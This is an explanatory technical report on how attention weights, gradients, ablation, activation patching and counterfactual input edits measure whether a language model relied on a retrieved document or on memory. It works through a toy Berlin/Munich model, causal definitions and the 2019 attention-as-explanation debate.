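# Which measures show what evidence a language model used: attention, gradients, ablation, activation patching and input edits

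## From documents to an answer inside a language model

Many language models answer questions from documents using retrieval-augmented generation. A search system retrieves passages that look relevant, a program places them in the prompt before the user's question, and the model writes an answer, often citing one of the passages. If the model cites document A, the reader knows where to check the answer, but not whether the model used document A to produce it. The model may have drawn on another document in the prompt, or on something it learned in training, and added the citation afterwards.

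A company can lose money if its language model does not use the documents in its prompt. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, start from the case in which Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's false information about bereavement fares. They note that retrieval can put the correct policy in the prompt but cannot guarantee that the model uses it. An airline that knew which answers came from training could at least check those against the policy. Identifying them requires measuring reliance, which is whether a piece of information helped to produce the answer or was merely present. The measures of reliance all refer to parts of the model, so this section describes those parts first.

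### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. For example, a prompt might contain three documents and the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Documents A and B both give Berlin as the capital, and document C is a recipe for rye bread.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "capital" reflects only the token and its position. The vector then passes through the layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token position has its own residual stream. The vectors the model computes along the way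 are called its activations.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The heads move information between positions. For every position, a head computes a query, which encodes what kind of information would be useful there, a key, which encodes what kind of information the position has to offer, and a value, which is the content to pass on. The head compares the query at position i with the key at position j, for the current position and every earlier one:

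score(i, j) = (query i · key j) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, k)) over all positions k up to i

With three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then uses these weights to average the values, applies one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. The attention weights describe only where a head reads from, which Elhage and colleagues stress is separable from the computation of what it moves.

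Some heads do something close to copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the standard test for them, in which researchers hide an answer in a long stretch of irrelevant text and count how often a head puts its highest weight on the same token that the model is writing. In the Berlin prompt, such a head would attend most to "Berlin" in document A or B while the model writes "Berlin".

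The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, suppresses weak signals, and compresses the result back to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review evidence that these layers do most of the factual recall. When the residual stream represents the Golden Gate Bridge, an MLP's learned weights can add "in San Francisco". An MLP can likewise add "Berlin" to the stream at the word "Germany" without using any document.

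An MLP operates within a single position, so only attention heads can carry a document's content to the place where the model writes the answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally describes this consequence of the architecture. The content can also move in several steps. For example, one head may copy "Berlin" from document A into the tokens of the question, and a head in a later layer may carry it from there to the end of the prompt. Heads also carry recalled facts. Beckmann and Queloz report that recall typically happens at the position of the subject, from which heads can carry the result to later positions. So a head that reads from the word "Germany" inside document A may be carrying what the model learned in training rather than what the document states.

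At the last position, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks the next token from them. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as one contribution from every head, one from every MLP and one from the original token vector. (The decomposition treats a rescaling step, layer normalisation, as fixed.)

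The quantity to watch in what follows is the log-odds margin between two candidate answers:

margin = logit(Berlin) − logit(Munich) = ln [P(Berlin) / P(Munich)]

The two expressions are equal because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels. A margin of 0 means that the model gives the two answers equal probability, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of Berlin by about 2.7. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probability or accuracy. A component that adds 2 to Berlin's logit always adds 2 to the margin, but it can raise Berlin's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The margin also rises when an intervention only lowers the rival answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

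### Context and parametric memory

"Berlin" can reach the last position from two sources, the context and parametric memory. The context is the text that the model receives at the time of the question, including the retrieved documents. Parametric memory is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by where the information is stored, with information from the context held in activations, mainly the keys and values that the model keeps for later tokens, and usable without changing the weights.

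When the prompt and the model's memory agree, the answer is the same whichever one supplied it. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, give the example of a prompt that describes Paris and then asks where the Eiffel Tower is. The model could get the correct answer from recall, from the text, or from both. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, ran a controlled version with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. When the question is the capital of France, the expected answer is "Paris" after a document that states the fact, after one about the capital of Canada, and after a sentence about melting snow. The models gave the expected answers in the large majority of runs.

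To tell whether an answer came from the text or from the model's memory, researchers usually make the two disagree. Monea and colleagues wrote paragraphs that imply falsehoods, such as an Eiffel Tower in Rome, and offered each model a choice between the text's answer and the true one. Without an instruction to rely on the text, Mistral-7B chose the text's answer 90% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 1% of the time. Newer models also vary. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran 31 models on 47,299 prompts that first name a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for that country's capital. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, though model families differed widely. Rewording the question alone changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. The researchers also asked for the same facts without the false statement.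 On a set of book authors, several small models recalled none of them, so when these models repeated the false author, they had no memorised answer to give instead.

How a prompt presents a claim also affects whether a model follows it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept a false claim fixed and varied its stated authority. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim that grass is purple in 90% of cases when the prompt presented it as definite, and in 14% when the prompt called it an unverified rumour.

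Because the choice is this sensitive to phrasing, a conflict test is weak evidence about ordinary use. A model that follows a false document in the test may still answer from memory when the document is true. Brink and colleagues also object that conflict tests conflate where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict between sources. They instead gave the model only one source for each answer. They checked which names from Wikipedia passages a model could produce without the passage, then deleted those names, which forced recall, and left in the names it could not produce. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations separated the two cases with an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, while classifiers given only the passage text reached 0.65 to 0.67. The activations therefore carry information about the source, at least when only one source is available,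 whereas the Berlin prompt makes both available.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gave this problem its name. Yu and colleagues compared nine models' activations with and without a Wikipedia passage in the prompt, using older passages that the models had probably seen in training and newer ones that they probably had not. This comparison distinguished older from newer passages with an area under the ROC curve of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Adding features from the models' outputs barely improved this on average. However, the result concerns exposure in training, which makes recall possible but does not prove that it happened. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not certify the source of any single answer.

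A document's score is also harder to interpret when the model already knows what the document says. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of software documentation that correctly describes a command the model already knows. A method that scores passages by how much the response depends on them may give this documentation a score near zero, which would also fit a passage unrelated to the question.

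### Five measures

This report covers five of the measures researchers have proposed for what a model relied on. Attention weights show how much each head reads from each token position. Gradient attributions estimate how strongly an answer's score would respond to a very small change in each part of the input. Ablation removes a document, or neutralises a component inside the model, and measures the change in the output. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Counterfactual edits make a controlled change to the input, such as replacing "Berlin" with "Munich" in one document, to test whether the answer changes.

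*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes observing a computation from intervening in it. Inspecting attention weights is observation, and ablating a head is intervention. The measures also differ in the access they require. Counterfactual input edits require only the ability to send prompts to the model. The other four measures require access to its weights or activations, except when ablation means deleting a document from the prompt.

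### The running example

A small artificial model lets us compare the five measures against a known answer. It keeps the question about Germany and the three documents but reduces the rest to arithmetic.

Let a describe document A: a = +1 if the document gives Berlin as the capital, 0 if the document is absent, and −1 if it gives Munich. Let b describe document B in the same way. Let m be 1 if parametric memory is available and 0 if it is not; memory, where available, favours Berlin. The model first computes an internal activation s, which combines the two documents, and then the log-odds margin y of Berlin over Munich:

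s = min(1, a + b)

y = 6s + 2m − 1

The minimum caps the support for Berlin at 1, so one document that gives Berlin counts as much as two. There is no corresponding floor, so two documents that give Munich make s equal to −2. The −1 at the end makes the model lean slightly towards Munich when nothing else is available.

In the original prompt, both documents give Berlin (a = b = 1, so s = 1) and memory is available (m = 1). The margin is therefore 6 + 2 − 1 = 7, which gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of Berlin. If Berlin and Munich are the only possible answers, the probability of Berlin is 99.9%.

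The example also shows why the margin is a better scale than the probability. Memory always adds 2 to the margin, but its effect on the probability of Berlin depends on which documents are present. With both documents, memory raises the margin from 5 to 7 and the probability from 99.3% to 99.9%. With no documents, it raises the margin from −1 to 1 and the probability from 27% to 73%.

Document C does not appear in either equation, so its contents cannot affect the answer, but most of the model's attention goes to it.

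This is a toy model. No real language model consists of two equations, and nobody can switch off a real model's memory by setting one variable to zero. The toy is useful because we can read from its equations what produced "Berlin", which is the very question in dispute for a real model.

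## What it means for an answer to rest on a piece of evidence

In the toy model, document A, document B or memory alone would have been enough to produce the answer "Berlin". The equations specify everything that happens when the model gives that answer, but which source the answer rests on also depends on what "rests on" means. The five measures disagree partly because each is based on a different meaning.

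### Accurate explanations and convincing ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. If a program highlights the sentence in document A that names Berlin as the capital, the highlight is plausible whether or not the model used that sentence. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would act on reasoning that the model never carried out.

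People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would need to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the correct answers does not help either, since a faithful explanation must also fit the model's mistakes. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

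Researchers therefore test explanations against the model's behaviour. The usual test for highlights is erasure, which means deleting the top-ranked words and checking whether the answer changes, or keeping only those words and checking whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this treats the parts of the input as contributing independently. Documents A and B don't contribute independently, because what A adds depends on whether B is present, so a faithful highlight on A could still fail the test.

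Researchers have not agreed on a test to replace erasure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the proxies depend on different assumptions and give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected any explanation simpler than the model to fail on some inputs, so they proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

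### Presence, access, necessity, sufficiency and mediation

A document is present if it is in the prompt, and the model has access to it if attention heads carry information from it to later positions. An answer may not rely on a document even when both conditions hold. The toy model attends mostly to document C, which has no effect on the answer. Something similar happens in trained models. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) gave small transformers prompts that assign several values to the same key, where only the last value is correct. On every example, the blocks of text that received most of the attention included at least one outdated value.

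Allchin defines necessity and sufficiency by masking, which stops the model from reading a chosen block of the prompt. A block is necessary if masking it changes the answer the model gives with the full prompt. A set of blocks is sufficient if the model still answers correctly when it can read only those blocks and the question. When only one record held the answer, necessity and sufficiency coincided. Masking that record changed the answer in 98% of cases, while masking a random other block never changed it.

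In the toy model, removing document A leaves the margin at 7, because document B keeps s at 1. Removing B instead gives the same result. Removing both lowers the margin to 1, which still favours Berlin because memory suffices. The answer changes to Munich only when we remove memory as well, which lowers the margin to −1. A, B and memory are therefore redundant, since each is sufficient for the answer Berlin and none is necessary.

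To create redundancy, Allchin planted copies of the record that held the answer. Masking any single copy then no longer changed the answer. The interventions could still identify which copies were each sufficient, but Allchin concludes that the answer cannot reveal which of several equally good copies the model used. A record can also be sufficient without the model relying on it when given the full prompt. In a task that required following a chain of records, hiding most of the chain often led the model to copy the only value still visible. It then gave the right answer by a shortcut it may not have taken with the full prompt.

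An internal component mediates the effect of evidence on an answer if it carries that effect from the input to the output. In the toy model, removing both documents lowers s from 1 to 0 and the margin from 7 to 1. If we remove both documents but hold s at 1, the margin stays at 7, so the documents affect the margin only through s, and memory affects it by a route that bypasses s.

Showing that a document affects an activation and that the activation affects the answer does not always establish that the activation mediates an effect of the document on the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why with an example. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

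The toy model behaves the same way. Replacing "Berlin" with "Munich" in document A alone lowers s from 1 to 0. Forcing s down to −1 would change the answer, but the edit to A does not, because at s = 0 memory still keeps the margin in Berlin's favour. Mueller expects such broken chains to be normal in neural networks, except where all the information passes through a single bottleneck. A claim that a document influenced an answer through some component therefore needs a test of the whole path.

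### Actual causes and backups

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test used in law: but for this event, would the outcome have occurred? Applied to A, B and memory one at a time, it implies that none of them caused the answer. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a definition that avoids this result. In plain words, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

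1. The facts and the outcome all really occurred.
2. Changing all the facts in the set would have changed the outcome, if necessary while some other facts are held as they really were.
3. No smaller set taken from these facts also meets conditions 1 and 2.

Each fact in the set is then part of a cause. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have been enough to start the forest fire. The lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it.

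Suppose the only change we consider making to the toy model's sources is removing them. The answer stays "Berlin" if we remove any one or two of A, B and memory, but changes if we remove all three. The three together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. Condition 3 excludes document C because adding it to the set makes no difference.

This verdict depends on which outcome we explain. If we ask why the margin was exactly 7, memory is a cause by itself, because removing it lowers the margin to 5. Documents A and B together are another cause.

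What an answer rests on also depends on the alternatives we allow. If we can edit a document to state "Munich" as well as remove it, we can change the answer by editing A and removing memory, without touching B, so the set of three is no longer the smallest. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, describes a case where the choice of alternatives determines whether a contributor is part of the cause. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full lethal dose. If Julie could have given nothing, then under Halpern's definition her dose is the cause and Jane's is not part of it. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, both doses are part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Julie's options should not determine what Jane did. The same issue arises with language models when one method deletes a document and another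 rewrites it. The two methods test different alternatives, so they can give different results for the same answer without either being wrong.

In the toy model, memory always adds to the margin. A different problem, called preemption, arises when a backup would have produced the outcome if the actual cause had not. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it. Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fixed, the bottle stays intact if Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, whichever facts we hold fixed. Cases like this led the philosopher David Lewis to revise his counterfactual theory of causation, according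 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

We can turn the toy model into a case of preemption by letting memory add its 2 only when s is 0. With both documents in place, memory adds nothing and the margin is 5. If we remove both documents, memory adds its 2, the margin is 1 and the answer is still "Berlin". The documents therefore fail a but-for test, even though they alone supported the original answer. If we remove them and also hold memory's contribution at zero, as it was when they were present, the answer changes to "Munich". Documents A and B together are therefore the cause, and memory is not part of it. Someone who can only delete documents would see "Berlin" in both versions of the model and could not tell them apart.

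Real models also have backups, such as the attention heads Mueller cites that take over when researchers ablate others. In 2024 it was less clear whether several components in large language models redundantly produce the same effect at the same time. Mueller knew of no demonstrated case and thought that effects usually add up, which leaves each component detectable. Redundancy is easier to create among documents, as Allchin's planted copies show. A search system also creates it when it returns several passages stating the same fact.

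*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) shows how attribution methods can go wrong under preemption. In its example, a bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all others outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Her credit played no role because the bank never checked it, but SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features, tends to split the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit. Under the but-for test, neither is a cause, because she would still have been rejected as a man with bad credit or as a woman with good credit. Halpern's definition identifies her gender as the cause by holding fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check.

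The drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of variables. In a 60-minute test by Urbaniak and colleagues, exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. Their method samples combinations instead and reached roughly 73 to 145 variables, but it can miss a rare combination that matters.

### Having a reason and answering because of it

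A person may have good evidence for a belief but hold it for another reason, such as wishful thinking. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, calls such a belief justifiable but not justified. It would be justified only if the person held it because of the evidence, a connection epistemologists call the basing relation. Similarly, a retrieval system that puts the right document in the prompt gives the model good evidence for an answer, but the model may still base its answer on something else.

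Most accounts of basing are causal, meaning that the reason must produce or sustain the belief. On the related dispositional account, as summarised in Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017), a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. This resembles the but-for test and has the same trouble with redundancy, since the toy model still answers "Berlin" when it loses document A. Korcz's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares redundant reasons to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. Either the corner legs or the middle leg could hold it up alone. When two reasons would each be enough, the belief rests on both. This fits the verdict that A, B and memory are all part of the cause.

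The philosopher Marshall Swain's counterfactual account roughly also counts a reason that would have caused the belief if the actual cause had been absent. In the preemption version of the toy model, memory would then be a basis for the answer although it contributed nothing. That may suit a theory of justification, since a person with a good reason in reserve is arguably better placed than one without, but it doesn't suit a record of what happened. Korcz retells the example of a lamp that a timer switches on at 7:00 while someone stands ready to do it if the timer fails. Such a record should list only the timer as the cause.

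Causal accounts face the problem of deviant causal chains. Korcz quotes an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is startled, spills his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but the first belief is not part of his evidence for the second.

A document can likewise affect an answer without supporting it. With the rye bread recipe in its prompt, a real model might call Berlin "a city of good bakeries", or give the same answer with less confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence reduced language models' confidence and accuracy. A method that scores documents by their effect on the probability of the whole response could therefore rank the recipe highly, even though the recipe doesn't support Berlin over Munich.

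Philosophers have tried to exclude deviant chains by restricting which causes count. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which excludes Sylvia's case because the spilled tea comes in between. Under his proposal, a conclusion also does not rest on premises two steps back in the reasoning. This would fit transformers poorly, because a document's content may pass through many layers before it reaches the answer. Korcz instead requires every link in the chain to be a belief, a reason or an inference, but admits that it is hard to say exactly which events qualify.

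Documents allow a more practical test, because researchers can change their contents. If both documents in the toy model give Munich, the answer becomes Munich. Changing rye to wheat in the recipe does not affect the answer. Passing this test shows that the document's content made the difference, but it does not prove good reasoning, since a model that repeats the most frequent city name in its prompt could also pass.

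### Reliance without beliefs

The basing relation may not apply to language models, because it connects reasons to beliefs and the models may not have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) note that dictionaries and animal tracks in snow carry information without believing it. On their account, a belief is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text do not have to meet that standard, because a false representation is not defective if it predicts the text well. They accept that further training for truthfulness could introduce the standard, so some models may have beliefs and others not.

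Other philosophers would require more. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts a person who believes something because of a fortune cookie with one whose brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has the beliefs, but it is not her reason for them. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, argues that beliefs cannot rest on brain processing, which casts doubt on treating a network's activations as reasons.

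Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the vocabulary to language models by function, without any claim about inner experience, and concludes that their outputs lack proper basing. In a compiler-optimisation task, a model's actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than its explanations were correct. In a task that involved tuning training settings, 90% of its explanations were correct but only 60% of its actions succeeded. These figures are weak evidence about basing, because an action based on a correct explanation can still fail, just as a treatment based on a correct diagnosis can. A direct test would be to change the model's explanation and check whether its action changes too.

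Causal reliance does not require beliefs. Halpern's definition covers forest fires and broken bottles, and Allchin's definitions mention only masks and answers. We can therefore say that an answer rests on a document if the document is part of an actual cause of the answer and the document's effect depends on what it states. The model does not have to treat the document as a reason. Nor does the document have to be good evidence, since a model can rely on a false document as heavily as on a true one.

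### Five tests for a measure

A measure of reliance should be causal, meaning its scores should match the effects of intervening on the evidence. A quantity that usually accompanies reliance can still mislead in a particular case. Urbaniak and colleagues add that a method should distinguish the causal paths that were active in that case from those that were not.

It should also be specific to content. The log-odds margin helps by comparing Berlin with Munich directly, which leaves out effects on the style or length of the response. Rewriting a document's claim helps on the input side, because the document's position and most of its words stay the same.

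A measure of reliance should not give document A a score of zero merely because document B repeats it. Testing every combination is rarely feasible, but Mueller recommends a partial remedy for internal components, which is to ablate a component where it is active and activate it where it is not. The equivalent for documents is to add A to a prompt that has no other source. In the toy model without memory, this raises the margin from −1 to 5.

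The test should use states that the model really enters. Mueller repeats an example from the researcher Neel Nanda, in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle. Replacing both activations with their averages puts the pair at the centre of the circle, a state that no input produces, so the model's response may reveal little about its normal operation. This requirement is harder to meet when the test must also handle redundancy, because removing several sources at once, or removing the documents while freezing memory's contribution at zero, is more likely to create a state that never occurs naturally.

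Finally, the result should be stable across reasonable choices of method, such as the text that replaces a deleted document. A stable result can still be inaccurate. In Allchin's task with outdated values, the three most-attended blocks were about as consistent across training runs as the evidence sets found by masking, even though attention also went to outdated values. Results can also differ without either being wrong, because deleting a document and rewriting it test different alternatives.

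## Attention weights

In the toy model, document C receives most of the attention but has no effect on the answer. But attention weights are the most convenient of the five measures, because the model already computes them while writing the answer. Researchers often display them as a heatmap, with the words that received the most attention in the darkest colour. This can mislead because it leaves out what happens to the information after a head has read it.

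### What a weight measures

An attention weight is the share of a head's reading at position i that comes from position j. Softmax computes these shares from the query-key scores, and the head uses them to add up vectors:

output(i) = sum of weight(i, j) × f(j) over all positions j up to i

Here f(j) is the value vector at position j, transformed by the head's output matrix. The weight is therefore only one of two factors that determine what position i receives from position j.

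Weights are also relative. Adding 10 to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a document that matches the query poorly can still get a high weight if everything else in the prompt matches even less. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to assign weight somewhere even when the prompt contains nothing useful to it.

Each attention weight belongs to one head in one layer. BERT, an older transformer that many of these studies use, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 weights for every pair of positions. To give a document a single attention score, researchers have to choose how to combine these weights.

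### Large weights on short vectors

A position can have a large attention weight and still contribute almost nothing to a head's output if its vector f(j) is close to zero. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the product weight × f(j), called norm-weighted attention. They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives large weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a paragraph, but earlier researchers had found that changing these weights did not affect BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the separator's weight and the length of its f(j)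 largely cancelled out, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter vectors, which reduced their contribution, while their weights were almost unrelated to how common they were.

They then trained a German-to-English translation model and matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, using lengths instead of weights reduced the alignment error rate from 29.8 to 25.0, where 0 would be perfect agreement with the reference alignment. The lengths therefore give more sensible matches, which is evidence that the explanation is plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, but not that it is faithful.

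Models that generate text often give a large weight to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this to the rule that each position can read only itself and earlier positions. Every later position can therefore read the first token, which receives no information from other tokens, making it a convenient place for surplus attention. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), models form the sink within two layers, even without the special token that normally opens the text, and the sink's vector carries no meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the sink is useful because it prevents too much mixing of information between tokens.

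Sinks may have some effect on the output, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that they carry global information that affects it. But if the first token cannot attend to later tokens, it cannot carry information from the documents that follow it, so the attention weight on it is not evidence that the model relied on any of them.

Suppose one head in the toy model gives weights of 0.15 to document A, 0.15 to B and 0.70 to C, and the transformed vectors have lengths of 4, 4 and 0.1. The norm-weighted scores are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.07, which correctly rank C last.

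### What later layers do with the information

Norm-weighted attention uses a vector's length but not its direction, so it would fail if C's vector were also 4 long. C would then score 2.8, the highest of the three. But if the vector encodes baking rather than cities, it may not affect the difference between the logits for Berlin and Munich at all. A vector of the same length could also favour Munich.

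Even a vector that favours Berlin may not affect the output. A later head or MLP may cancel it by adding an opposing vector, or may not respond to it.

In *Warranted Attention*, Yu and Ha (2026) separate reading an item from using it by adding a gate that multiplies each item's contribution to the attention output by a number between 0.05 and 1. Unlike attention weights, the gated weights do not have to add up to 1, so the model can reduce one item's contribution without increasing another's. In a test on HotpotQA, where a model had to pick out the passages that support an answer, the average gate was 0.89 for supporting passages, 0.51 for hard distractors and 0.47 for random ones. The gate had no labels of its own, but the task rewarded finding the supporting passages.

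The gate reduced the share of unsupported selections only slightly, from 22.7% in the same model with its gates fixed at 1 to 22.2%. It mattered more in a model that predicts events from historical records. There, adding an ungated attention path made the predictions worse on three datasets, and the gate recovered most or all of the loss on each. These experiments show that information a model reads can hurt its predictions. They don't measure how much of that information an ordinary transformer discards, because Yu and Ha retrained the models with the gate in place.

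### Information from other positions

By the middle layers, an earlier head may have copied "Berlin" from document A into the model's representation of the question. A large attention weight on the question may therefore reflect information that came from a document. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) conclude in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that this mixing makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations.

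They proposed attention rollout, which follows the weights back through the layers to the input. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes it, the method first averages each layer's table of attention weights, A, with the identity matrix, I:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

The identity matrix represents what the residual stream carries forward at the same position. Multiplying the tables for successive layers adds up the weights of all the paths from each input token to each later position.

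For example, suppose that "Germany" in the question attends to document A with a weight of 0.8 in layer 1, and the last position attends to "Germany" with a weight of 0.6 in layer 2. If the last position never attends directly to document A, its raw attention to A is 0, but its rollout score for A is (0.5 × 0.6) × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.12.

Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with both ablation and gradients better than raw attention did. But rollout still uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the value vectors and the MLPs. It also assumes that the residual stream always accounts for half of the information. If every layer attends mostly to document C, rollout will rank C first, as raw attention does.

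### The debate of 2019

Researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before transformers dominated the field. Most of the models in dispute used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time. The researchers ran it in both directions so that each word's vector could reflect all the other words. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier made its prediction from that average alone, so the weights looked like a natural explanation of the decision.

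In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights for two properties they thought a faithful explanation should have. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

For the first test, they compared each text's attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For contrast, they tested a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging. The table gives some of the average correlations, with a range where the two classes differed.

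| Task | LSTM, attention and gradients | LSTM, attention and leaving words out | Simple model, attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Irrelevant words could add noise to these rankings and lower the correlations. But noise alone would not explain why, in the LSTM, the rankings from gradients and from leaving words out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

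For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. In one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" gave effectively the same prediction. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words there strongly indicate the diagnosis.

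Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter to the model's decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's classification changed. Setting the highest weight to zero usually had more effect than doing the same to a random one, but the classification stayed the same in the vast majority of cases.

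That result alone is weak evidence against attention. Serrano and Smith note that several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to classify it, the same redundancy as with documents A and B. In a stronger test, they removed items one at a time, in the order given by different rankings, until the decision changed. In all 16 models that processed words or sentences in context, removing items in gradient order changed the decision sooner than removing them in attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Neither ranking was necessarily the best possible, but removing a smaller set of items than the attention ranking required would often have changed the decision.

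They also varied how much context each vector contained. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when the vectors reflected only neighbouring words, and fewer still when they reflected no context. In models without context, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This is probably because a recurrent network spreads the information from a few important words across the whole text, so a weight on one position no longer corresponds to one word.

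Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false. They proposed four tests of their own, all on LSTMs:

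- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to give every word the same weight. On two news datasets this barely reduced performance, with F1 scores falling from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They set these datasets aside, because a model that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything.
- **Different random seeds.** They trained the same model eight times to see how much the weights vary by chance. For patients without diabetes the weights already varied widely, which made the altered weights that Jain and Wallace had found there less surprising.
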